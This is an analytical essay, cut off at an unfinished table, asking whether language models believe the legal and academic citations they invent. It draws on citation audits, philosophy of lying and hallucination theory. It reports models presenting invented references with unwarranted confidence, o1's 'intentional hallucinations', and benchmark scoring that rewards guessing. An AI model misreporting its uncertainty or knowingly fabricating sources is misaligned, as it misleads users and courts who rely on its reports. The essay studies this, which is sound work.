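# Do language models believe the legal and academic citations they invent?

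## What a fabricated citation is, and what it would take for one to be sincere

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. When a user asks for sources, a model sometimes cites a court decision, journal article or book that does not exist, giving a title, names, a year and page numbers in the usual format. This is a fabricated citation, often called a "hallucinated citation". Lawyers have filed them in court, and researchers have published them in peer-reviewed journals. The newest models seem to produce far fewer, according to an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, that UA.News described in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

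People who find a fabricated citation often say that the model lied, made an honest mistake, or was just making things up. Someone who lies about a book's existence believes the book doesn't exist, someone who makes an honest mistake believes it does, and someone who is making things up may have no view either way. Which description fits a language model depends on what, if anything, inside the model functions as a belief about the cited work.

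### How a model produces a reference without looking anything up

A model without a search tool can't look up a reference. It generates one the same way it generates any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

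Suppose a user wants papers on recognising objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The request makes certain title words likely, those words make certain conferences likely, and the conference makes a certain page range likely. One reference in a published paper fits this pattern. It lists four authors, a title about an "event spatio-temporal transformer", the 2023 meeting of the signal-processing conference ICASSP, and pages 1–5. Papers at that conference do typically run from page 1 to page 5, but the proceedings contain no such paper. Legal citations are well suited to the same process. The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin told the news agency AFP that they always follow the same format and that a model can easily fill in the template (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

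The loop also produces correct references. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the actual next token more probable. When thousands of other papers cite a work, training can adjust the weights toward its title and authors thousands of times, until the right continuation is by far the most probable one. So a model that looks nothing up may still have information about a given work. Some accounts, such as *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*, explain fabricated references by the fact that language models predict text from statistical patterns and do not "know" whether information is accurate. Prediction does explain how a fabricated citation can arise, but it also produces real ones, so the mechanism alone cannot show that nothing like knowledge is involved in either.

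### Fabricated and corrupted citations

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, while a corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets some details wrong, for example by adding invented co-authors or attaching another work's identifier. The most detailed classification of real examples is in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which covers 100 false references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. The AI-detection company GPTZero found these references by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, each of which had passed review by three to five experts.

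| Kind of error | Share | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | No overlap with any real work | A 2021 article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and invented details together | *MuSR*, a real paper, with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier leads to a different paper | A preprint on few-shot learning whose number opens a paper with another title and other authors |
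| Placeholder | 2% | Template text that nobody filled in | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A title that suits the field but matches no work | A 2023 piece on induction heads in GPT-2 under the name "Nanda, N." |

The shares are rough because Ansari did all the coding alone, from GPTZero's notes, and the categories overlap. A total fabrication, for example, also has a title that suits its field. He therefore gave each reference a primary and a secondary code. Semantic hallucination makes up 1% of the primary codes but 63% of the secondary ones. He presents the fact that all 100 references combined several kinds of failure as a critical finding, but his procedure more or less guaranteed this by requiring a secondary code for each reference.

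Partial attribute corruption also includes citations that are hard to classify as either corrupted or fabricated. The *MuSR* reference is plainly corrupted, but another in the category lists nine power-systems engineers who did publish together in 2020 and gets the title, volume, issue and page range wrong. It could be a garbled memory of their real paper or an invented paper with real names attached. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) handled this by checking where the cited work should be. If they found a similar publication there by the listed authors, they recorded a rephrased title; if they found nothing, or an unrelated paper by other people, they recorded a "fully mysterious" citation.

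The distinction between corrupted and fabricated citations matters for sincerity because a reference contains several claims. If a speaker is 90% sure of each of five details (title, authors, venue, year, pages), and errors in them are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. A speaker who remembers a real work well could therefore easily produce a corrupted citation through an ordinary slip. A fabricated citation needs a different explanation, since there is no work to remember.

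One exception is an invented computer-vision reference that Ansari traced to an early version of someone else's preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He infers that a model repeated the false reference from its training data, though a person could also have copied it by hand, so this inference is uncertain. If a model did repeat it, the reference would be grounded, meaning that something in the training data supports it even though the work does not exist, and the model would resemble a student who trusts a bad bibliography.

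### How many have reached the public record

Charlotin has kept a public database of court decisions on AI-generated errors since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In June, 1,116 of the 1,600 cases then recorded were American. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models. Some of it may be due to delay, since courts rule some time after a party files.

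Charlotin's inclusion rules, set out on the database's own page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, limit what the number covers. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. This excludes invented cases that no judge noticed and those that a colleague caught before filing. Coverage also depends on how open a country's courts are and on what people send in. Charlotin's database had 173 Canadian cases in June, while Courtready, a separate Canadian tracker, listed 284 decisions by 4 November 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). For the United Kingdom, he had 59 cases in June, while Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones. These gaps suggest an undercount, but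 the dates and rules differ too much to measure it.

The database also overcounts fabricated citations, because it includes false quotations from real judgments and misdescriptions of real holdings alongside invented cases. When the company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in court filings, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The share of invented cases looks higher in Canada, where 230 of Courtready's 284 decisions involved them.

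For the question of sincerity, the more serious gap is that court records contain little information about the model. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 American cases from the database and found that most did not identify the AI tool. Half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT. Without the tool and the prompt, nobody can question the model that produced the reference. Even Mata v. Avianca, the landmark 2023 New York case, provides more evidence about the lawyers' state of mind than about ChatGPT's.

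The largest count for scholarly papers comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked up each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and helped repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar found some of the rest.

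Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, and the rate stayed roughly flat until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues use that rate as a baseline and count only the excess above it as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending this to December gives 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 in these four collections.

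The design avoids the hard task of judging individual references, but it cannot identify which ones are false. Because it relies on titles, it is a poor guide to corrupted citations and does not detect real works cited for claims they do not make. In the Google Scholar step, the team accepted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so an invented reference that enough people had copied would pass. The link to language models is indirect, though fairly strong. The rise follows the spread of chatbots, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44).

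Two of their findings are consistent with a model filling in a template. First, most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for papers where half or more failed to match. We would expect this if a model returns real and invented works in the same list and the author keeps both. Second, when the names on an invented work belonged to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers named on comparable real references. A text predictor would tend to produce the names that appear most often in print.

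A second audit, of biomedical papers only, found far smaller numbers. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and other colleagues (2026) scanned nearly 2.5 million papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Late in 2025 the rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700 references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about one in 370 for the same archive.

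Most of this twentyfold gap probably comes from how Topaz and colleagues chose what to check. They examined only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it indexes, and compared the record under that number with the details in the citing paper. A nonexistent article has no number of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number or a number that leads nowhere. The audit therefore caught mostly the fabrications that Ansari would also code as identifier hijacking, and left out those with no identifier. Three human reviewers estimated that 91% of the references the system flagged were truly fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology notes in its summary of the letter, the validation did not measure how many it missed. The audit is therefore better evidence that fabricated citations have increased over time than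 of how common they are.

The smallest audit is the easiest to trust reference by reference, because Bienz and colleagues checked every flagged citation by hand. They examined the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computing conferences, counting both rephrased titles and fully mysterious citations as errors. They found no such errors in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. None of the papers' authors had acknowledged using AI to generate citations, and Bienz and colleagues say they cannot prove that AI produced any of the errors.

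All these counts are limited to citations that remained after a person had read the model's output, or failed to read it, and decided to use it. In experiments that simply ask models for references, the invented share has ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary of studies from 2023 to 2025. We know from the public record that fabricated citations are common enough to matter and look right to experts, but we cannot tell from it what state the model was in when it wrote them.

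### What sincerity requires

Topaz and colleagues treat every reference as an implicit assertion that a source exists and supports the claim beside it. This section concerns only the assertion that the source exists. Calling it sincere is a claim about the speaker, and philosophers have fairly exact terms for that claim.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams distinguished two virtues: accuracy, the care a person takes to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity, the disposition to say what one actually believes. A sincere assertion is therefore one the speaker believes, and it may well be false. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief with seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions he cited or misrepresented them. Claude had written the brief, and according to The Straits Times's account of the court's order, the lawyer had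 believed the output was accurate. In Williams's terms, he fell short on accuracy, but nothing in that account makes him insincere. Whether Claude was sincere is a separate question, which the judge had no reason to address.

On the traditional definition, which James Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception, to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it is true. A lie can therefore turn out to be true by accident. A fabricated citation would count as a lie only if the model believed the work did not exist and gave the reference to make the user believe it did. A search that fails to find the work shows that the citation is false, but it doesn't show whether the model met either condition.

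In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made a related distinction between truthful AI systems, which avoid stating falsehoods, and honest ones, which say only what they believe. They preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world without settling whether the system has beliefs. Every fabricated citation that a model offers as real fails that standard. Whether it is also dishonest is harder to judge, because that depends on whether the model has beliefs.

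Belief also comes in degrees. Credence is a speaker's confidence in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A bare citation, with no "I think" or "please check this", conveys high credence. Suppose a law clerk half-remembers a case, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it exists, and cites it in a memo without comment. It isn't clear that this is a lie on the traditional definition, but the clerk has misreported their uncertainty by stating the case with more confidence than their information supports.

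A speaker who cites a work may believe that it exists, believe that it does not, or have no good evidence either way. Discussions of fabricated citations often confuse these states, and the last two are the easiest to mix up. Finding that a model has no firm belief that a case is real does not show that it believes the case is fake, and so does not show that it lied.

Someone with no direct evidence that a work exists can still have reason to think it real or invented, depending on where the title came from. Someone who meets an unfamiliar title in a respectable bibliography has good reason to think the work is real, because most entries in such bibliographies are. Someone who makes up a title in the style of the field should think it probably isn't real, because plausible titles vastly outnumber actual works. So what a model should believe about a reference depends heavily on whether it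 carries any information about how it arrived at that reference, by something like recall or by something like composition.

Citations are a good place to look for answers, for two reasons. First, outsiders can usually check whether a cited work exists, which is why Zhao and colleagues chose citations for their audit. People can dispute whether a moral or political statement is false before they even consider whether the speaker meant it. Second, a real work has fixed properties. A lawyer who knows a decision can normally say which court issued it, roughly when, and who won. A scholar who knows an article can name an author and say what it argues. A speaker who has only invented a title has no such facts to draw on and must invent the rest too, perhaps differently each time.

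Neither advantage is perfect. People can remember that a book exists but forget who wrote it, so a missing detail is weak evidence of invention, and a fluent guesser may give the same likely author twice. Checking existence is also getting harder. Bienz and colleagues investigated a citation to a paper that did not appear in the named proceedings, and found its title on the networking site ResearchGate, on an unfinished document with empty figures. Someone had uploaded the document on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

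There are three competing views of fabricated citations. The first is that they are sincere mistakes, because the model has something that works like a belief that the case or article exists, and the citation expresses it. The second is that the model misreports its own uncertainty. It carries information that the reference is doubtful, or even false, but states it more confidently than this information supports. The third is that the model has no belief that the citation could sincerely express, so the citation is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to its truth.

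## The view that invented citations are sincere mistakes

On this view, a model that cites a nonexistent article believes the article is real, to the extent that it believes anything. The best argument for this is that the model writes real and invented references by the same token-by-token process, which doesn't require it to believe that the invented ones are false. So if a model's correct references express beliefs, its invented ones seem to express the same kind of belief.

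### Believing the parts and believing the whole

In a made-up example, a model fills in the five fields of a reference, starting with the title, and each value has a 0.8 chance of being right if the earlier fields are right. The whole reference is then right only about 33% of the time, even though the model chose a value that was probably right at every step.

If believing something means being well over 50% confident in it, the model could believe each field of a citation, such as the author or year, while writing it. But a consistent speaker with that confidence in each field would not believe the whole reference. This is the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. She can admit this in her preface, but a bare citation includes no such warning.

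The claim that a work exists is weaker than the claim that every detail of its citation is right, and it depends mostly on the title. In the example, the title is right in 80% of references. In 33% every detail is right, and another 47% cite real works but get other details wrong. If we treat the remaining 20% as fabricated, the model could sincerely believe that every work it cites exists and be mistaken about one in five.

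Real references show a roughly similar split. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without a search tool, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 referred to real works but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known work. In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates it from when the topic was popular.

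Niimi told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure. It still got something wrong in 85 of the 100 references, which is what we would expect if it had no sign that those details were doubtful. This is weak evidence, because Niimi also required five papers per topic and allowed no explanations.

The five-field example favors the sincere-mistake view by treating the title as a single item that the model either has or lacks. But models write titles piece by piece and can assemble them from several sources. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 gave a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Some of the author names, the opening of the title and the name of the journal seem to come from different real publications. The training data supports each of these pieces but not their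 combination. A speaker could believe that every piece belongs to some real paper without believing that this paper exists.

We would also expect a belief about the whole work to be fairly stable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and all three were wrong. A dissertation has one title, so the chatbot can't consistently have believed all three. It may still have favoured one, with the randomness in picking tokens obscuring the preference.

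We also can't read a credence directly from the model's probabilities, because these concern which text comes next. If 500 real papers suit a request equally well, an ideal model might give each a probability of 1 in 500, even though all of them certainly exist. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes the related point that models trained only to predict text usually give accurate probabilities for the next token, but these don't directly measure uncertainty about the meaning of a long answer.

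The view is most persuasive when a model mixes up works it has plenty of information about. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 produced a citation with the same authors and journal as a real 2020 article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which has 19,612 citations, but with a title that partly resembles those of survey papers on the same subject. People honestly misremember in much the same way, by merging two things they have read. But people can usually tell whether they are recalling a title or guessing it, so the comparison supports sincerity only when the model can't tell the difference.

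### Why training on true statements can still produce false ones

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that confident falsehoods can arise without false training data or any willingness to deceive. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a rule, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that all the training data is true and that each document contains at most one such fact.

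The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt the idea to a model that generates text. The model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the claims it produces with probability z appear in real text with an average frequency of z. This differs from being right about 70% of the claims in which one has 70% confidence, because it measures the model against how often people write the claims.

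They also need the share of facts seen once, which is the number of facts that appear in exactly one training document, divided by the number of documents. With probability at least 99% over possible training sets, the following bound holds:

H ≥ S − M − 300 × (T / F) − 7 / √n

H is the rate at which the model generates false claims, S is the share of facts seen once in training, and M measures the model's miscalibration, with 0 meaning perfect calibration. T and F are the numbers of true facts and plausible falsehoods of the relevant kind, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny because plausible falsehoods usually far outnumber facts and training sets are huge. A well-calibrated model's rate of false claims must therefore be at least about equal to the share of facts of that kind that appear only once in its training data.

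The proof starts with a method for estimating how much remains unseen, which goes back to Alan Turing. If we set aside one training document at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the training data is exactly S, so S is a good estimate of how often a new document will contain an unseen fact. For example, if half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that no other report mentions, about half of future reports will describe a lunch that isn't in the data.

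A calibrated model has to reproduce that rate, so about half the lunch reports it generates must also be new. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data makes all the unseen reports equally likely, which means the model can't tell which are true. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost every new report the model generates is false.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that are asked questions and may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining, when it first learns to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They stress that errors are inevitable only for such base models. Developers train chatbots further, which can reduce calibration, as it did for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. The bound may therefore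 be of little use in predicting the errors of the chatbot a lawyer uses. It is also hard to check on a commercial model, because miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often can't observe (Miao and Kearns, 2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*).

The bound has a more basic limit as evidence about sincerity. This is clearest in an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala describe to show that they could not have proved a much higher rate. The algorithm keeps a list of every fact in its training data. When S is small, most of its outputs come from this list, but with probability S it outputs a random claim that is not on the list. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates at a rate close to S. Since nearly all claims that are not on the list are false, an algorithm like this could label all its inventions as probably false and still meet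 the bound.

The bound explains why a model might generate falsehoods, but it does not show that the model cannot recognise them. Kalai and Vempala accept this, and describe earlier findings that models "know" when they are hallucinating as consistent with their work, since even an ideal predictor would hallucinate. They say that their result limits how rarely a model can "lie", but they use the word for any statement that disagrees with the training data, whatever the speaker believes. To support the sincere-mistake view, we need a reason to think that a model can't tell what it has seen from what it hasn't.

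### References usually appear more than once

Kalai and Vempala also say that their bound probably doesn't apply to most references. Authors publish to be read, and even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent publications, few articles should therefore appear only once in a large training set. If S is close to zero, the bound is too, and a model doesn't have to invent titles for statistical reasons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may instead be limited capacity, because a model has to store a great deal besides references.

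This reasoning is less secure for court decisions. Legal databases republish them, but people don't list minor procedural rulings on their CVs as they do articles and books. For articles and books, though, the remark means that the bound doesn't explain fabricated citations. It is also compatible with the rival views, because a model trained on several mentions of most real works might have enough information to detect that an invented one is unfamiliar.

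How much room it leaves depends on how many times a reference must appear in the training data before a model can recall it. Niimi's results suggest that "more than once" is far too few. He estimated that GPT-4.1 starts to move from composing references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and it reproduced them almost word for word only from about 1,200. These thresholds are uncertain because citation counts are a rough proxy for appearances in the training data, and Niimi had just 100 references from one model. Other models also invent many references, even though this isn't statistically necessary. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models and found hallucination rates from 11.4%, for GPT-5-mini, to 56.8%, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

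Limited memory capacity is a better basis for the sincere-mistake view than the original bound. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model that has to score any claim by how likely it is to be one of the known facts. The paper assumes that the model saw every true fact in training, that the facts follow no pattern, and that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber them. The model is constrained only by its memory. Its problem resembles that of a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set and saves space by sometimes accepting an item that does not.

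Guo and Li proved that, under the usual training penalty for wrong probabilities, the most efficient solution for a model with too little memory is to give all true facts the same high score and most falsehoods a score of zero. Instead of becoming unsure about everything, the model gives the remaining falsehoods exactly the same high score as the facts. If the model stores b bits of information per fact, these high-scoring falsehoods make up a share 2⁻ᵇ of all falsehoods.

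Suppose there are 10 million plausible references, of which 10,000 are real, and the model stores 10 bits for each real one. About one in 1,024 of the false references, or roughly 9,800, then gets the same score as the real ones, so almost half of the high-scoring references do not exist. No cut-off on that score can separate them, because any cut-off that rejects these false references also rejects all the real ones, so nothing marks the false ones as false.

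Guo and Li tested the theory on small models trained to recognise random strings of letters, and found that a group of false strings scored as high as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and on random 13-digit numbers. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes. Across twelve runs, the information in the model's scores was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. Real ISBNs followed the same pattern as random numbers, so pretraining did not noticeably help the model avoid the trade-off.

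Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, reached a similar limit and then added general rules to the problem. In their setup, when the total information in a model is fixed, using more of it for rules leaves less for arbitrary facts. This may matter for references, which combine rules and facts. For example, a model might learn the rule that a conference's papers usually run from page 1 to page 5. This helps it write a convincing reference, but not identify which papers the conference published.

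These results fall well short of showing that most fabricated citations are sincere. Real titles and author lists have patterns that random strings lack, and nobody knows how many bits a commercial model devotes to each paper. Most falsehoods also get a score of zero in Guo and Li's optimal solution. With 10 bits per fact, a model could recognise 1,023 out of 1,024 invented references as false if it scored them. Most fabricated citations could therefore be sincere only if models mostly write the few false references they wouldn't recognise as false. That could happen if the same stored information guides both writing and recognition, because models would then be most likely to write the false titles that seem familiar. Guo and Li tested only recognition, so their experiments don't settle whether it does.

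### What we should observe if the view is right

If a model sincerely believes that an article it invented is real, it should say that the article exists when asked in a new session. In the original session, it can see its earlier answer and may simply stay consistent with it. A fair test compares its answers with those it gives about equally obscure real works, since even an honest speaker would hesitate about those. A confident yes only modestly supports the view, because a bluffer would also say yes. Frequent denials would be harder to reconcile with it.

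False answers can look as certain as true ones. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made even though they had the correct answer. Most of these errors came with lower certainty, but between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers also came with low certainty, so hesitation alone does not show that a model has made something up. The errors in this study differ from fabricated citations, which have no correct record to retrieve.

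The view also implies that researchers should find no sign inside the model that an invented reference is false. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, should do no better than chance at telling invented works from equally obscure real ones. The view would gain support if researchers found a circuit that wrongly registers an invented name as familiar. Evidence that the model registers the name as unfamiliar would count against the view, but less strongly than evidence that it registers the reference as false, because many real works are unfamiliar too.

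Finally, rewarding honesty should make no difference, because someone who sincerely believes a falsehood has nothing to admit. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that could help to test this. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model with a credence of 0.95 in a nonexistent article should still cite it, while one with a credence of 0.3 should decline. If the scoring covers only whether the work exists, the model in the five-field example, which has a credence of 0.8 that it does, should cite it at a threshold of 0.75 and decline at 0.9. The test works only if the reward does not also lead the model to check its answer more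 carefully, since a sincere speaker who checks can discover a mistake.

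## The view that models misreport their own uncertainty

A fabricated citation is a sincere mistake only if the model has no information suggesting that the work may not exist. There are reasons to think models often have such information. A title that recurs in the training data should leave a different trace in the model from one that nobody has used, and even the memory-limited model in Guo and Li's theory could recognise most invented references as false.

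A reference has fields for an author, a year and a page range but none for uncertainty, so a title the model has just made up looks the same as one that appeared in thousands of its training documents. If the model has information that distinguishes the two but presents both without qualification, it overstates its confidence in the invented one, like the law clerk who cited a half-remembered case without comment.

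### Believing it false, or merely having grounds for doubt

The strong form of this view holds that the model has something like a belief that the cited work does not exist, but presents it as real anyway. This meets most of the traditional definition of a lie. The weak form holds only that the model has grounds for doubt and does not mention them.

The strong form would require evidence that the model treats a particular reference as invented while writing it. An internal signal for "invented" would help, as would reasoning text in which the model notes that it can't recall a real source and then gives a reference anyway. OpenAI reported roughly this behavior in its reasoning model o1 and called it "intentional hallucinations".

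The weak form doesn't require a model to believe that any particular reference is fake. Suppose a model writes 100 references to obscure articles, 20 of them are real, and it can't tell which. If it has learned that references of this kind are right about a fifth of the time, it has grounds to doubt every one of them, and stating all 100 without comment misreports its uncertainty. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that pretrained models are calibrated and "can't tell fact from fiction". If both claims are true, the strong form looks unlikely for such models, but the weak form is still possible.

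In these proofs, a model can be perfectly calibrated without representing any statement as doubtful, because calibration only requires it to match the frequencies of statements. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could have produced. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia.

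"Having grounds" is also ambiguous. The law clerk has registered the doubt. Someone else might have all the information needed to doubt a case and never put it together, which is careless but not insincere. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it most commonly stands for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". The initials don't match, so anyone who compared the answer with the question would have reason to doubt it. It is less clear whether the model could easily make that comparison, because models process text in tokens and often handle single letters badly. A model misreports its uncertainty in a sense that bears on sincerity only if the information is available to whatever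 produces the sentence, not just present somewhere in the system.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the best-known explanation of why a model would not express its uncertainty. Its second half covers the stage after pretraining, when developers could in principle train the falsehoods away. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam, who guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff on written ones because a blank answer earns nothing.

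Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". However unsure the model is, a guess can't score worse than declining to answer and will sometimes score better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale and gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a passable answer with invented content.

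The remedy they propose is the scoring rule described earlier, under which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose a reference has a 20% chance of being real. Under right-or-wrong scoring, giving it has an expected score of 0.2 and declining scores zero, so a model that maximises its score gives the reference. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but the formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) The expected score is then 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, and the same model should decline.

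Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with an example close to a fabricated citation. They asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

| Chatbot | Title it gave | University and year it gave |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
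| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

Three chatbots that each give one wrong title could all be sincerely mistaken, unlike the single chatbot in OpenAI's summary that gave three. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" has a better example for the misreporting view. It reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, when the model was told to answer only if it knew. DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and the true date is in autumn. By answering under that instruction, it implied that it knew the date, but its three different answers show that it didn't.

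A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows the incentive to guess. According to the summary by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

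This shows that guessing can raise a model's score, but not that the scoring caused the habit of guessing. Neither version of the paper reports training one model under right-or-wrong scoring and a similar one with penalties to see which invents more. The benchmarks in the review mostly cover mathematics, programming and exam-style questions, so the explanation also assumes that a model carries the habit over to requests for sources, which seems likely enough.

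### From rewarded guessing to knowing that one is guessing

Even if the incentive argument is right and training does reward models for guessing, a model may not know when it is guessing. A student taught never to leave a blank may fill in every box without asking himself which answers he knows. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, regardless of why the model gave them. Some of the pressure to guess is also indirect, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and between finished models. That selection can favor models that guess even if the models are unaware that they are guessing.

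Right-or-wrong scoring may even make an awareness of guessing useless. To score well, a model has to rank its candidate answers and give the best one, but it never has to judge whether that answer is likely to be right, because it should answer either way. This makes it hard to infer concealed doubt from the incentive. The paper's proof starts from "the test-taker's beliefs" about the correct answer and shows that answering is the best policy whatever those beliefs are, so it assumes that models have beliefs instead of showing that they do. And because the best policy is the same at a credence of 0.05 as at 0.95, the fact that a model answers is no evidence of its credence if it follows that policy perfectly.

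GPT-4's calibration got worse after pretraining, and there are two possible explanations. The later training may have left the model's information about its uncertainty intact but taught it to answer as if that information weren't there, which would be misreporting. Or the training may have overwritten the information, in which case the finished model is overconfident but sincere.

Better evidence comes from changing the incentive and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models then at the frontier. In one condition they asked only the question. In others they also stated the scoring, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. They also tried a consistency check, in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and declines to answer if the two results disagree.

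| Model | Right / wrong, plain question | Right / wrong, with consistency check | Score at a 1-point penalty, scoring unstated | Same, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
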